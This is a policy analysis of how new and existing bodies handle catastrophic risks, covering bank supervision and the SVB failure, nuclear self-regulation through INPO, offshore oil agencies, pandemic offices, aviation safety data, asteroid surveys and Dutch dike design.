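Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that an employer should give hard-to-measure work to people who have no easily measured tasks to distract them. Governments have often tried something similar after a disaster by creating a separate body to prevent the next one, and the nuclear industry did so itself after Three Mile Island. Several of these bodies did useful work, but some later lost their staff or their independence, and one that Congress had established by law had no staff for about a year.

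### New bodies for financial stability

Parliament abolished Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) in the Financial Services Act 2012 and divided its work. The Prudential Regulation Authority, now part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers, while the Financial Conduct Authority regulates how firms treat customers. A Financial Policy Committee at the Bank watches for threats to the whole financial system. No one at the FSA had been responsible for this. The committee can order the two regulators to use certain tools, such as limits on risky mortgages, and it sets a buffer of extra capital that banks build up in good years.

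In March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy, the committee cut this buffer from 1% of risk-weighted assets to zero. Banks could then absorb losses without selling assets to restore their capital ratios. In the earlier example of ten banks that all had to sell at once, lowering the required ratio from 5% to 3% would have made the sales unnecessary. But the government was also guaranteeing loans and paying wages, so it is hard to tell how much the smaller buffer helped.

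The committee had less success outside banking. In September 2022, falling prices for UK government bonds forced pension funds that had invested with borrowed money to sell bonds, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought about £19bn of bonds to stop the spiral. The committee had examined the funds' borrowing in 2018, but it had no power to order them to borrow less.

The United States created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and most of its voting members run other agencies with their own priorities. The council can place a financial firm that is not a bank under Federal Reserve supervision if the firm's failure could threaten the financial system. It did this to four firms, including AIG and the insurer MetLife. MetLife sued and won in 2016, and by the end of 2018 the council had released the other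 three.

### How a stress test works

The new bodies also relied on stress tests, in which a supervisor estimates how much a bank would lose in a specified disaster. The estimate covers extreme losses that a 99% value-at-risk figure can leave out.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of debt and $10 billion of capital. The supervisor writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices, and then estimates the loss on each kind of asset.

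| Asset | Amount | Share lost in the scenario | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Mortgages | $50 billion | 4% | $2 billion |
| Company loans | $40 billion | 10% | $4 billion |
| Total | $100 billion | | $6 billion |

The bank would have $4 billion of capital left. If the supervisor requires at least $5 billion after the losses, the bank fails the test, even though it is solvent today. It could pass by raising $1 billion from shareholders or by selling $10 billion of company loans for cash, which would reduce its losses in the test by $1 billion. A real test also allows for the bank's income during the recession.

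The result depends heavily on the scenario. Suppose another bank with $10 billion of capital holds $60 billion of ten-year government bonds that pay 2% interest. In a recession with falling interest rates, the bonds would gain value and the bank would look very safe. If rates rose to 4%, the bonds would lose about 16% of their value, or nearly $10 billion, almost all the bank's capital.

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, argues that uniform rules can increase systemic risk by making banks behave alike. If every bank has to pass the same test, each has a reason to hold the assets that do best in it. Banks that failed the recession test might all replace company loans with government bonds, and a rise in interest rates would then hurt them all. Supervisors can reduce this risk by varying the scenarios and keeping some details of their models secret, but banks complain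 that they then can't predict how much capital they will need.

Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision since 2025, said in September 2026 that the Fed would soon consider making its tests for large banks more transparent, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *Fed Başkan Yardımcısından SBV itirafı*. More predictable tests would help banks plan, but would also make it easier for them to choose assets that suit the test. Danielsson's argument is stronger against uniform tests than against separate stability bodies, because a body that studies the whole system is well placed to notice when banks are becoming too similar.

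### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-dated securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew over $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day. Together, these withdrawals would have equalled about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The trouble soon spread to two other banks, and the government had to take extraordinary measures to contain it.

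Supervisors had found many of SVB's problems but were slow to act on them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks (Federal Reserve, 2023). The *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision describes how supervisors found six weaknesses in SVB's liquidity management in November 2021 but hesitated to lower its rating because they had rated it satisfactory that July. In August 2022 they downgraded the bank for the first time since 2017. They then spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, and it failed before they delivered the agreement.

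SVB also repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests from July 2022. Its managers arranged more funding too slowly and switched to less conservative assumptions. Supervisors should have demanded immediate action because the shortfall broke a federal regulation, but they accepted the bank's description of it as "operational".

A shortage of staff is only a partial explanation. The team supervising SVB grew from about eight people to 20 in 2021, more than three times the number the FSA had used for RBS, a far larger bank. The review, led by Michael Barr, then the vice chair for supervision, blamed a culture that put too much weight on consensus and gathering more evidence. It also blamed the Federal Reserve's response to a 2018 law that relaxed bank regulation and a shift towards less assertive supervision.

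Bowman later commissioned another review from the consulting firm Starling. In preliminary findings described in NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026), Starling also criticised supervisors for acting slowly. It attributed this partly to a "culture of risk aversion", in which some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain, and partly to confusion over who could make decisions. But it rejected the claim that the 2018 changes caused the delays. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to "rewrite history". She had earlier questioned Starling's links to Randal Quarles, who led bank supervision at the Federal Reserve until October 2021.

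The preliminary report mostly assesses three earlier government reviews (Campbell 2026, *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*), so it offers little new evidence on whether the 2018 changes mattered. Barr and Bowman also have a stake in the answer, since Barr was in charge of supervision during SVB's last months and Bowman wants lighter regulation. Their reviews still agree that supervisors knew, or should have known, about serious problems and did too little. An examiner who acts too harshly may hear complaints at once, while one who waits usually faces no consequences unless the bank fails.

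### Booms and cuts to supervision

In *Booms and Busts and the Regulatory Cycle* (Barr, 2025), a July speech, Barr argues that regulation tends to weaken while the economy is doing well, as it did before the Great Depression, the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s and the 2008 crisis. Savings and loan institutions were lenders that specialised in mortgages. When many got into trouble, Congress and regulators loosened the rules, hoping the lenders would recover, and some insolvent institutions stayed open and lost more money. Resolving the crisis cost $160 billion, about 5% of a year's national output.

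Barr blames short memories and industry lobbying. His three cases cannot show how often regulators loosen rules without causing a crisis. He also counts a failure to keep up with new financial products as weakening. This makes the pattern easier to find, because a crisis usually reveals something the rules did not cover. His best evidence is that during the Depression, banks failed less often in American states with stricter regulation, such as higher capital requirements.

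In October 2025 Bowman told staff that she planned to cut the Federal Reserve's supervision and regulation division from 500 employees to about 350 by the end of 2026 (Banking Dive). The division also runs the annual stress tests (Quartz, *Federal Reserve plans to cut banking oversight staff by 30%*). Barr warned that the cuts would make it harder for supervisors to act quickly and said their capacity had taken nearly a decade to build (Free Malaysia Today, *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount*, 2025). In November 2026 he said he saw no immediate danger but feared a gradual weakening (Reuters, *M. Barr, de la Fed, craint que les changements réglementaires n'accroissent les risques dans le secteur financier*, 2026).

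Bowman defends the changes in *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*, a January 2026 speech, by arguing that some routine supervisory practices divert attention from the risks that could bring down a bank. SVB's case partly supports her argument, since its board often treated supervisors' findings as a compliance exercise. But the unresolved findings also covered liquidity and interest rate risks, which destroyed the bank.

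Some of her other changes address the delays. Examiners can now raise concerns with senior supervisors through monthly reports. She also plans to put five regional leaders in charge of supervision and rely less on committees, which she says gave staff "plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. But the Federal Reserve is also considering raising the asset thresholds for its stricter rules. SVB grew so fast that it was still adapting to those rules in 2022, and higher thresholds would delay them further for a similar bank.

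The cuts could also reinforce the caution among examiners that Bowman's own review criticised. Several people told the Wall Street Journal that supervisors had sidelined examiners or taken them off the job after banks complained to Bowman, according to Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight*. If these anonymous accounts are accurate, examiners have a new reason to wait for certainty before acting.

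New standards for taking action may matter even more for tail risks. Under the Federal Reserve's 2026 principles, staff can take enforcement action over an unsafe practice only if it creates "an abnormal probability of abnormal harm" to a bank's finances. FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats* reports Warren's claim that a rule from two other bank regulators requires material harm to be likely, not just possible or plausible. Few people would say that a practice with a 2% chance each year of destroying a bank is likely to destroy it, but if 50 banks adopted it, one would fail each year on average. The Federal Reserve's wording leaves more room for action, because an examiner could argue that 2% is abnormally high.

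### A nuclear industry that inspects itself

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO sends teams of experienced plant staff to inspect each plant against criteria broader and more demanding than the NRC's minimum rules, according to *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a report by the US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor. It also studies incidents and warns other operators about problems that could recur at their plants, which nobody had done after the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

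INPO rates each plant and shares the ratings confidentially with the heads of its member companies, so a chief executive whose plant is badly run has to explain a poor rating to her peers. The industry's mutual insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who is scathing about the NRC, writes that a plant would find it nearly impossible to get insurance without joining INPO.

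American law also gives the companies a reason to care about one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all the reactors must contribute. Suppose there are 100 reactors and the shared bill is $10 billion, or $100 million for each reactor. A careless owner with one reactor would pay only 1%, which weakens its incentive to be careful, although it would also lose an expensive plant. The other owners would pay 99%, so they have a strong incentive to inspect its plant. An accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the companies supported the institute because they recognised that one company's actions affected them all.

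The NRC can order a company to shut down a reactor, but INPO cannot. A company that ignores INPO's inspectors therefore risks a more serious confrontation with the NRC. Peer pressure would probably be weaker without that threat.

No American power reactor has had a core melt since 1979. If the *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years were right, there would be an 80% chance of seeing no melts in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then, so the absence of melts does not show that plants became safer than the study had estimated. It does suggest that plants are safer than the record up to 1979 implied. That record, one melt in about 400 reactor-years, would predict 11 melts over the later period, although a rate based on a single accident is very uncertain. Any improvement was not due to INPO alone, because the NRC tightened its rules and companies improved operator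 training in the same years.

Peer inspection has missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, had argued that the industry could not be trusted to regulate itself and that the NRC lacked the resources or commitment to regulate it. The report's main evidence was safety problems that the NRC had left unresolved for years, which counts more against the NRC than against peer inspection.

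After Deepwater Horizon, the national commission considered recommending a similar institute for oil companies. Reilly, its co-chair, said that any such body should add to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Oil companies had less reason to cooperate than nuclear power companies, most of which had regional monopolies in 1979. Oil companies competed for leases and technology, and they did not share liability as reactor owners did.

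### The offshore agency's break-up and reunion

After Deepwater Horizon, the Interior Department split the Minerals Management Service into three bodies, one each for revenue, leasing and safety. It completed the split in 2011. Nearly 15 years later, on 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum merged the leasing and safety bureaus into a new Marine Minerals Administration.

The Interior Department's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the order creating the agency, says the separate bureaus duplicated management and support staff. It attributes Deepwater Horizon mainly to failures by companies rather than to the old agency's structure, whereas the national commission had criticised both. The merger partly restores the old agency's conflict of interest because one director will again be responsible for both leasing and safety, although revenue collection stays in a separate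 office. The order also lists the administration's goal of "energy dominance" among the reasons for the merger.

Officials carried out about 11,980 inspections of offshore oil and gas structures in 2025, an average of roughly nine for each of the nearly 1,300 structures, though this count does not show how thorough the inspections were. Under the order, the safety rules introduced since 2010 remain in place and the new director must expand the inspection programme, so the merged agency may inspect rigs more often than the old one did. But the proposed federal budget for 2027 would cut its staff and funding, according to Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*.

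People who had investigated the old agency warned that the merger could weaken safety oversight (Stevenson, 2026, *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*). Two days before Burgum signed the order, senior Democrats asked Congress's auditors to investigate. But there was little general alarm. Some members of Congress seemed unfamiliar with the plan, according to *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Jared Huffman's office. Earlier orders from the interior secretary had created the separation, so Burgum could reverse it without a vote in Congress.

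### Two White House pandemic offices

President Obama's National Security Council created a directorate for global health security and biodefence in 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. The Trump administration disbanded it in 2018, less than two years before COVID-19 emerged, and moved its duties to other parts of the council.

Congress tried to give its successor a firmer basis by requiring, in the PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022, a White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office opened in 2023 and had 15 employees at its peak in 2024, according to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*. They wrote a playbook for responding to outbreaks and coordinated policy on biological threats. The remaining Biden-era staff left after President Trump returned to the White House in 2025. Gerald Parker, his administration's choice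 to lead the office, also resigned, and the office was empty by mid-2025.

In July 2026, during a large Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the administration appointed Sara Brenner, a former Food and Drug Administration official, to lead the office. She was its only employee. The White House said three of its policy councils were handling pandemic preparedness together. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* argues that moving the work into the National Security Council was not necessarily a step backwards, because other work on biological threats was already there. But the administration also reduced the number of officials doing this work.

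Unfinished work gives some idea of the effect of understaffing. In 2025 Trump ordered officials to write new rules within months for research that could make pathogens more dangerous. More than a year later, the White House still had not issued them, and a former official told NOTUS that the staff responsible kept changing. It is much harder to say whether a fully staffed office would have improved the response to any outbreak, because the White House depends on health agencies that were also losing staff.

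### What helped an institution last

| Body | Basis | Main power | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Policy Committee and PRA | Statute, 2012 | Direct regulators; supervise banks | Both still operate |
| Financial Stability Oversight Council | Statute, 2010 | Place other financial firms under Federal Reserve supervision | Still exists; released the last such firm in 2018 |
| INPO | Agreement among companies, 1979 | Inspections, ratings and peer pressure, with the NRC as a backstop | Still operates |
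| Separate offshore safety bureau | Interior secretary's orders, 2010–2011 | Inspect rigs and penalise companies | Merged with the leasing bureau |
| White House biodefence directorate | Presidential decision, 2016 | Coordinate agencies | Disbanded in 2018 |
| White House pandemic office | Statute, 2022 | Coordinate agencies | One official |

A statute protects a body's existence much better than its work. The White House could empty the pandemic office while the law stayed in force. The law did make the office easier to restart, because the administration only had to appoint someone, but one person cannot do the work of a staff of 15. Congress could require a minimum staff and a separate budget, though a reluctant president might still leave posts vacant.

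A secure budget doesn't guarantee stability either. The Federal Reserve pays for supervision from its own income, so it doesn't depend on Congress for yearly funding, but its leaders decided to cut the supervision staff. Legal powers also work only if officials are willing to use them. SVB's supervisors had much stronger powers than INPO's inspectors and still did not make the bank correct its problems in time.

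INPO has lasted longest, without a statute or taxpayers' money, because its members lose money and public trust when another company has an accident. The offshore safety bureau and the pandemic offices mainly protected people who had no particular reason to follow an agency reorganisation. The survival of Britain's financial stability bodies suggests that a powerful host institution can also defend a body, since the Bank of England would lose authority if Parliament abolished them. But politicians can still change a body's priorities. In 2023 Parliament gave the PRA a secondary objective of supporting economic growth and international competitiveness, the same concern that had discouraged the FSA from tightening capital rules before the crisis.

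## When did an existing regulatory field help against catastrophe?

Instead of creating a new body to deal with a catastrophic risk, governments can sometimes give the work to people who already do something similar. Those people may help before a catastrophe, by finding and reducing the danger, or afterwards, by limiting the damage and preventing a repeat. Help beforehand is more valuable, but it is less common because officials often don't see the need to reassign anyone until after a disaster.

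### Polio workers against Ebola

On 20 July 2014 a man with Ebola flew from Liberia to Lagos, a Nigerian city of 21 million people. Doctors at a private hospital first treated him for malaria, then suspected Ebola and isolated him. He may have exposed 72 people at the airport and the hospital. According to *Infectious disease outbreak preparedness and response in Nigeria*, some observers feared a "potential apocalyptic urban outbreak".

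Three days after he landed, officials opened an emergency centre to run the response, copying one that Nigeria had set up in October 2012 to fight polio. The polio centre's deputy manager took charge, and several of its staff moved to the new centre. Shuaib, Gunnala and colleagues (2014), in *Ebola Virus Disease Outbreak*, report that tracers followed 894 contacts and made about 18,500 visits, or roughly one visit per contact on each of the 21 days of monitoring. Nigeria had 20 cases and eight deaths, with no new cases after 31 August. The WHO declared the country free of Ebola on 20 October, ending an outbreak of 93 days.

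*The Role of the Polio Program Infrastructure in Response to Ebola Virus* (Vaz, Mkanda and colleagues, 2016) describes what the polio programme contributed besides a management structure. Staff who normally searched communities for people with sudden paralysis, a sign of polio, looked for Ebola contacts instead. They recorded their visits on mobile phones, a method the programme had used to track vaccination teams. They also had experience persuading reluctant families to cooperate.

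Nigeria's Ebola response was weakest at tasks that polio work had not involved. Polio campaigns do not need isolation wards, and at first few Nigerian health workers were willing to staff one, partly because they had not been trained to treat Ebola patients. Money also reached the centre slowly, so the Lagos State government and outside organisations paid for the early work.

Both accounts come from staff of organisations that took part in the response, and neither can show what would have happened without the polio centre. *An account of the Ebola virus disease outbreak in Nigeria* also credits the quick diagnosis of the first patient, leadership from Lagos State and support from private companies. In Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, the disease spread for several weeks before doctors diagnosed it. Nigeria had about 45 contacts per case, so an outbreak of 1,000 cases would have meant tracing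 some 45,000 people. The plan for Lagos provided for just over 150 tracers. The polio staff probably succeeded because they started while the outbreak was still small enough for them to handle.

This kind of capacity lasts only as long as the routine programme that pays for it. Nigeria's polio centres helped with other outbreaks between 2014 and 2019, according to *The role of polio emergency operations centers*. But the country had stopped the spread of wild polio by 2020, which left the future of the centres uncertain.

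### Near misses in aviation

Airlines and their regulators traditionally learned from crashes. Investigators found the cause, and regulators changed the rules or the equipment. Sparrow (2009) argued in *Lessons from the Financial 'Accident'* that this method becomes less useful as it succeeds, because once regulators have dealt with the familiar causes of disaster, the next disaster will have an unfamiliar cause. They then have to study the precursors of disasters, and the precursors of those precursors, which takes imagination and is hard to organise or measure.

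The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made this change gradually. In 1997 it formed a safety team with the industry, which at first reviewed accidents going back to 1987, according to *Safer Skies*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA. As crashes became rarer, the team had fewer to learn from. In 2007 the FAA and industry created ASIAS, a database that combines safety information from airlines and government. It began with seven airlines and now has more than 220 operators.

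Much of the information comes from people who report their own mistakes. A pilot who expects a penalty for admitting an error has good reason to keep quiet, especially if nobody was hurt. The FAA therefore does not punish honest mistakes that people report voluntarily. It still takes legal action over reckless behaviour, flagrant violations and refusals to correct a problem.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that landed on a taxiway instead of a runway in 2017. Because the crew reported the mistake and spoke freely about it, the FAA learned that a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, which could have misled other pilots too. The agency gave up little by forgoing punishment, since without such reports it would seldom know whom to punish.

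Analysts can also find problems by combining many reports. Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. The combined data showed that the warning sometimes sounded when there was no danger, and that pilots were becoming less responsive to it. The safety team worked out what was causing the false alarms and reduced them.

Deaths per passenger on US commercial flights fell by 95% in the 20 years to 2018, by the FAA's own figures. Precursor data can explain only part of this, because the risk of dying had already fallen by 83% between 1998 and 2008, mostly before the precursor database existed. Werfelman (2024) describes research which found that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight had roughly halved every decade for 50 years. At that pace, the risk would fall by 75% in 20 years, so the US improvement was faster than the trend. But a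 few large crashes account for most deaths, so the size of the fall depends heavily on which years one compares.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and the Potomac collision

A new type of aircraft has no flight records for analysts to study. The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in March 2019, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). ASIAS's timeline lists a study of the aircraft only in 2019, after the first crash.

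Passengers depend on certification to establish that an aircraft is safe before it enters service. For the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated some of this work to Boeing. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the process led to a serious misunderstanding of MCAS, the flight-control software that contributed to both 737 MAX crashes.

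A report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher, blaming Boeing's technical assumptions and secrecy as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), the staff found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. The first crash gave Boeing and the FAA much more to learn from than a near miss would have, but the committee thought they had "gambled with the public's safety" after it, Good Morning America reported.

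Sparrow had warned of a similar danger in 2009. He wrote that when an issue is technical and out of public view, regulators depend on experts who mostly work for industry and naturally stress the benefits of their new technology. Voluntary reporting does not reduce this dependence, and close cooperation with companies could make it worse.

In another case, the FAA had the data and did not use it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 390 a month. According to FlightGlobal, the board's chair said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the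 FAA "could have used any time". Gizmodo reported that 85 of the encounters were serious, and that reviewers had examined near-collisions one at a time.

The NRC had made a similar mistake with its event reports before Three Mile Island. The FAA had even less excuse, because it had not acted on recommendations from local air traffic controllers who had raised concerns, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). The remedies in NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* include a public database of close encounters, which would let people outside the FAA look for patterns too.

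### A survey of asteroids

NASA began looking for dangerous asteroids without waiting for a disaster. In 1992 it concluded that those more than a kilometre wide posed the greatest hazard, and that a survey could find most of them within a decade. It estimates that an asteroid that large hits the Earth about once in a million years. A House committee asked for a catalogue in 1994, and NASA opened a programme office in 1998.

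ECN (2011) describes the target as a congressional order to find 90% of these asteroids. The deadline was 2008, according to the record of a U.S. House hearing. In December 2011, about three years after the deadline, NASA announced that it had found 93%.

The survey was cheap. *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2014) puts the programme's budget at $4 million a year from 2002 to 2009, and it had only one employee at NASA headquarters. The programme could stay small because astronomers already had telescopes and an international clearing house for sightings, the Minor Planet Center. No industry had to change its behaviour, so people had little reason to oppose it.

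Once an asteroid has been found, astronomers can calculate from its orbit whether it could hit the Earth in the next century. If none of the 93% is on a collision course, the remaining risk from asteroids of that size comes from the undiscovered 7%. By setting the target, Congress also made work on a catastrophe easy to measure, in Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, and gave NASA's staff a result to show every year.

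The next numerical target was not enough on its own. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres wide by 2020. Asteroids that size strike about once in 5,000 years and can devastate a region. Universe Today's *NASA Doesn't Receive Enough Money for Mandated Asteroid Search* reports that Congress provided no new money for the work. *NASA Needs More Money to Hunt Killer Space Rocks, Report Says* gives NASA's estimate of the cost as $800 million to $1 billion over 12 to 15 years, or about $67 million a year.

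The budget rose tenfold, to $40 million in 2014, but by then NASA had found only about 10% of these asteroids and expected to miss the deadline. One official was still managing the whole programme, which in 2013 had 64 grants, contracts and other funding arrangements.

### How high to build a dike

On 1 February 1953 a storm broke Dutch dikes in 67 places and killed more than 1,800 people. *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (van Dantzig, 1956) explains that engineers had traditionally built each dike to withstand the highest flood on record at that spot. They already had evidence that this was not enough. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder analysed 50 years of high tides at Hook of Holland and found that the chance of a flood fell steadily with its height but showed no sign of reaching zero. A government committee appointed in 1940 also concluded that floods had no practical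 upper limit. Even so, dikes had no specified level of safety before 1953, according to TU Delft's *Economic Optimization Example*. The German occupation may explain some of the delay, but it ended eight years before the storm.

After the flood, the government appointed a commission of hydraulic engineers. They drew on the Public Works Department, the meteorological institute and a hydraulic laboratory, and asked mathematicians to work out how high the dikes should be. David van Dantzig led the mathematicians' work and published a method for calculating the height.

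In its simplest form, raising a dike by x metres costs kx, where k is the cost per metre. The yearly chance of a flood is p₀ at present and falls to p₀e^(−ax), where a measures how quickly extra height reduces it. A flood destroys property worth V, so the expected loss is p₀Ve^(−ax) a year. Dividing this by the discount rate d gives the present value of all future losses. The best height minimises the total cost:

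kx + p₀Ve^(−ax)/d

At the minimum, a little more height costs exactly as much as it saves:

k = ap₀Ve^(−ax)/d

Solving for x gives the rule:

x = (1/a) ln(ap₀V/(kd))

Van Dantzig suggested cautious values for a large area protected by dikes 4.25 metres high: a = 2.6 per metre, p₀ = 0.0038, V = 10 billion guilders, k = 42 million guilders per metre, and d = 0.02, the interest rate minus the growth rate of wealth. With these values, ap₀V/(kd) is about 118, its natural logarithm is 4.77, and x is 1.83 metres.

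| | Dike at 4.25 m | Dike at 6.08 m |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a flood | 1 in 263 | About 1 in 31,000 |
| Expected loss per year | 38 million guilders | 0.32 million guilders |
| Present value of future losses | 1,900 million guilders | 16 million guilders |
| Cost of the extra height | None | 77 million guilders |

Van Dantzig's fuller calculation allowed for the land slowly sinking, and he judged about 6 metres safe enough. He refused to set a price on human lives and instead proposed multiplying V by a factor to cover them. He thought the authorities, not scientists, should choose that factor. Doubling V adds 27 centimetres to the dike's height.

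The rule also shows that officials can act sensibly without a precise probability. The best dike height rises with the logarithm of the flood risk, so a risk ten times higher than expected adds only 0.89 metres, at a cost of 37 million guilders. But the Dutch had the unusual advantage of long tide records that followed a simple pattern, whereas nuclear engineers had to rely on probabilistic risk assessment.

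Some of the formula's assumptions later stopped holding, but Eijgenraam (2006), in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*, found that analysts were still using it, and criticised the legal flood standards for relying on an incomplete and incorrect method. Eijgenraam (2009), in *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, explains that in a growing economy, planners should keep the expected yearly loss within a fixed range, rather than the chance of a flood. If the wealth behind a dike doubles, the same chance of a flood means twice the expected loss. With the values in the example, raising the dike another 27 centimetres would bring the loss back down.

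### Using existing bodies after a crisis

To explain why some responses to disaster succeed, Chatham House argues more broadly that a crisis speeds up the use of existing laws, agencies and international forums but rarely creates new ones. In the 2008 financial crisis, central banks and finance ministries could immediately lend to banks and guarantee their debts. Governments made the G20, an existing group of large economies, their main forum for economic cooperation. After the Chernobyl reactor disaster in 1986, governments used the IAEA to negotiate agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked.

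In 1986, the year of the Chernobyl accident, countries adopted conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping one another respond to them. They did not adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which deals with prevention, until 1994. The existing forum evidently made it easier to agree on how to respond to an accident than on how to prevent one.

Chatham House's contrasting cases suggest that a body also needs authority over the problem. The WHO existed long before COVID-19 but could not enforce its advice, and governments mostly acted independently. In 2017 the WannaCry cyberattack infected more than 200,000 computers within a day, but little international regulation followed because no international institution had jurisdiction. Chatham House concludes that governments should build up AI safety institutes and agree on procedures before an AI crisis, so that they do not have to improvise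 during one.

The argument rests on a few cases, and the nuclear industry's INPO counts against it. Power companies set up INPO as a new body after Three Mile Island, and it has lasted. Existing financial bodies also have a weaker record if prevention is counted, since the central banks and regulators that responded to the 2008 crisis had missed its build-up.

Acting after a disaster is most useful when the same hazard will return. The Dutch could rebuild for the next storm, and airlines could fix a fault before it brought down another aircraft. But an asteroid ten kilometres wide, which NASA expects to hit about once in 100 million years, might leave no survivors to prepare for another impact.

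## Do the cases show that broad fields crowd out work on catastrophic risk?

Investigators know a great deal about bank supervision before 2008 and refinery inspection before Texas City because, after both ended in disaster, they read the minutes, interviewed the staff and counted the inspections. Few people look as closely at an agency that hasn't had a catastrophe, whether it prevented one or was lucky. The famous cases therefore can't show how often large fields neglect a catastrophic risk, and they can easily mislead readers about the cause.

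### Judging regulators by their disasters

Suppose 200 agencies are each responsible for one tail risk. Half neglect it and have a 1-in-100 chance of disaster each year, while the other half manage it well and have a 1-in-1,000 chance. Over 20 years, about 18 of the neglectful agencies and two of the careful ones will have a disaster. A disaster is good evidence of neglect in this example, but two of the 20 agencies facing an inquiry did nothing wrong, and 82 neglectful agencies escape attention.

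An inquiry's finding that an agency was busy with routine work before a disaster is weak evidence of crowding out. If 20 of 200 agencies had disasters, but all 200 spent 90% of their time on routine work, every inquiry would find an agency that was busy with other things. The 180 agencies without a disaster would have been just as busy, so routine work would not explain why the other 20 had one.

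Some research also selects its cases by definition. Black's *Learning from Regulatory Disasters* uses "regulatory disaster" to mean a catastrophe to which the design or operation of the regulatory system contributed. A collection of such cases can explain how regulation fails, but it leaves out every agency that did its job.

Coglianese and Carrigan (2012) study how Americans judge their regulators after a disaster in *Oversight in Hindsight*. According to The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, they argue that a disaster can happen even when regulation works perfectly, because only a ban removes a risk, so a public that wants oil has to accept some chance of a spill. They also warn that politicians tend to act on incomplete facts after a disaster and may use the disaster to promote projects they already favoured.

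A disaster alone therefore proves little, but some of the best evidence in these cases predates the disaster, such as the FSA's board agendas and the actions from Exercise Alice that Britain's health department never assigned. Hindsight still affects how people interpret such facts. Bennear (2017), in *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret*, observes that reviews after a crisis often find that policy took too little account of extreme events. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, a commission found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes. That may have been a mistake or a reasonable limit on spending, and we can't tell which from the flood alone.

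Judgements made before a disaster can be just as unreliable. The Cato Institute's reviewer notes that President Obama and members of Congress generally praised the offshore oil regulator until the Deepwater Horizon exploded. In April 2007, a British minister said a National Audit Office review showed that the FSA was a world leader in several areas.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

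The most direct evidence of crowding out is an order that moves staff or money from the tail risk to routine duties. Agendas are also evidence if they show that senior officials kept running out of time for a danger they recognised. Changes in the routine workload can help distinguish crowding out from shared neglect. If routine duties crowd out work on the tail risk, that work should shrink as the duties grow and recover as they fall, whereas under shared neglect both should rise and fall together.

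The FSA's staff numbers support crowding out less than its agendas do. The team supervising RBS shrank from seven people in 2005 to the equivalent of 4.5 in October 2007. Managers had adopted a policy of "fewer, better staff" and merged the team with the one supervising Barclays, and some of its members then left to work on the wider market crisis. The FSA's reviewers do not attribute the fall to consumer work. By June 2011 the RBS team had 23 people while the FSA still regulated conduct, so having both duties evidently did not prevent a larger team.

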